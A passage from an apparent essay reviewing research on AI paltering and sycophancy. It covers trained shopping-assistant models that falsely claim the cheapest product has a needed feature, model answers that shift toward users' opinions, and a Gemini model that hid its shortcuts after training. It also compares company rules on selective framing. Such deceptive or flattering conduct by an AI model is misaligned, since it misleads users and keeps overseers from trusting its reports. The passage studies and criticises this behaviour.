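People care little about a rule about even numbers, and they may respond differently when the subject matters to them. GPT-5.1 is also an older model, and newer ones may choose their examples better.

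### True statements from a sales assistant

Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. For example, an adviser might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether training on human feedback makes models palter more often. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users.

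In most of their tests, the model was a shopping assistant. A customer could see the prices of three products and asked about a feature that she needed. The assistant also had a list of the products' features. For the cheapest product, Liang and colleagues varied whether the list showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't mention it. They recorded how often Llama-3-8b told customers that the cheapest product had the feature:

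| What the list showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The list doesn't mention the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Most of these changes are for the worse and consist of plain falsehoods or unsupported claims. Paltering also became much more common, and Liang and colleagues report that it increased more than empty rhetoric, vague wording or unverified claims did. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were much smaller.

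Paltering also did more damage after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value people got from their purchases. The loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed a little over 0.5. Perhaps the trained model left out facts that mattered more, although the estimates can't show this. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent. The raters were presumably judging the conversation and not the product, whose flaws they would discover later.

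To test whether the training had changed what the model represented or only what it told customers, Liang and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probabilities it assigned to the answers as its internal beliefs. After the training, the model's claims to customers depended much less on these probabilities. They conclude that the model had mainly become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it.

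Their conclusion is plausible, because the correct information was in the model's instructions the whole time. But a multiple-choice answer is also an output, and it may not match what the model represents when it is talking to a customer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses similar probabilities to study sycophancy but does not treat them as internal states. The experiment does show that the same model can give accurate answers in one setting and misleading ones in another, depending on what training rewarded.

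Training can also affect what a model leaves out of its account of itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a Google model that took more shortcuts without mentioning them after training had accidentally penalized it for writing about them.

### Relevance and bias

A defender of these systems could reply that a helpful answer has to be selective. In one of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles, and two of the three models have one. A good answer names those two and says which is cheaper, but can leave out the size of their dustbins. Listing every feature would make the answer less useful and no more honest. Batista and Griffiths also accept that in creative work, a chatbot should often go along with the user's ideas.

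Omission alone is not a fault, but that doesn't excuse the chatbots in these studies. Suppose the assistant recommends the third vacuum cleaner because it is the cheapest and has a large dustbin, both of which are true. It doesn't mention that the list gives no filter type, which is more relevant to the customer's question than either fact in the answer. The answer is incomplete because knowing this would change what she buys.

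AI companies have written rules about selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets a model choose what to emphasize and how to put things kindly. But the January 2026 version tells models not to deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, told models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. They also listed selective emphasis among the ways a model might improperly steer people toward its own agenda. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

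OpenAI's 2025 wording is closer to a test of completeness, since it concerns whether the missing information would make a difference. Anthropic's wording covers cases where nothing is missing but the framing misleads, like the news site that gives correct crime figures but puts crimes by immigrants in larger type. Both wordings depend on intention, however, and it is unclear whether a model that picks agreeable examples intends anything. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model only supports whatever the user has just said. If the user comes to believe that vaccines are dangerous, that is a side effect and not the chatbot's goal. Rules against deliberate deception may not cover this, which is one reason to have separate rules against sycophancy, as both companies do.

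It is also hard to test whether the model intended to mislead. It is easier to check whether an answer changes with the user's opinion, but an honest answer may change too, because an opinion can be evidence. A user who says she expects a negotiation to fail may have information that the model lacks. Atwell and colleagues therefore ask a model for a probability in three situations: when nobody has given an opinion, when an unnamed person has given one, and when the user has given the same one. Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of failure is 50 percent with no opinion, 60 percent when the unnamed person expects failure, and 75 percent when the user does. The first 10 points of the increase could be a reasonable response to evidence, and Atwell and colleagues count the other 15 as sycophancy.

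Several models showed strong evidence of sycophantic shifts when tested on forecasting how conversations would end, on moral judgments, and on what different cultures find acceptable. An advantage of the test method is that nobody needs to know the right answer. But it can overstate sycophancy when the user knows more than a stranger, as she might about her own negotiation.

The test also compares probabilities, but a chatbot can mislead through its choice of facts. Comparing the facts it gives to different users wouldn't show whether it misleads them, because people with different opinions may need different facts to correct their mistakes. Someone who is afraid of vaccines should probably hear how rare severe reactions are, while someone who thinks vaccines have no risks should hear that such reactions occur.

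A better test would be to have users with opposite opinions ask a chatbot the same question and see how its answers change their opinions. The chatbot has selected what was relevant to each user if they end up closer to each other and to the truth, and what was agreeable if each becomes more certain of their original opinion. By this standard, the default chatbot in the number task was biased, since the most relevant example for someone who thinks the numbers must go up by two is a sequence that doesn't.

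This test would miss a chatbot that hid a fund's risks from everyone, because it would sway all its users in the same direction. A tester would have to vary the seller's interests instead. Liang and colleagues did something like this when they instructed models to serve a company as well as its customers, and every kind of misleading language they measured became more common. But the tester must still judge, for each answer, whether the missing facts would have changed the user's mind, and people often disagree about this. When Liang and colleagues asked hundreds of people to identify misleading language in models' answers, the raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.
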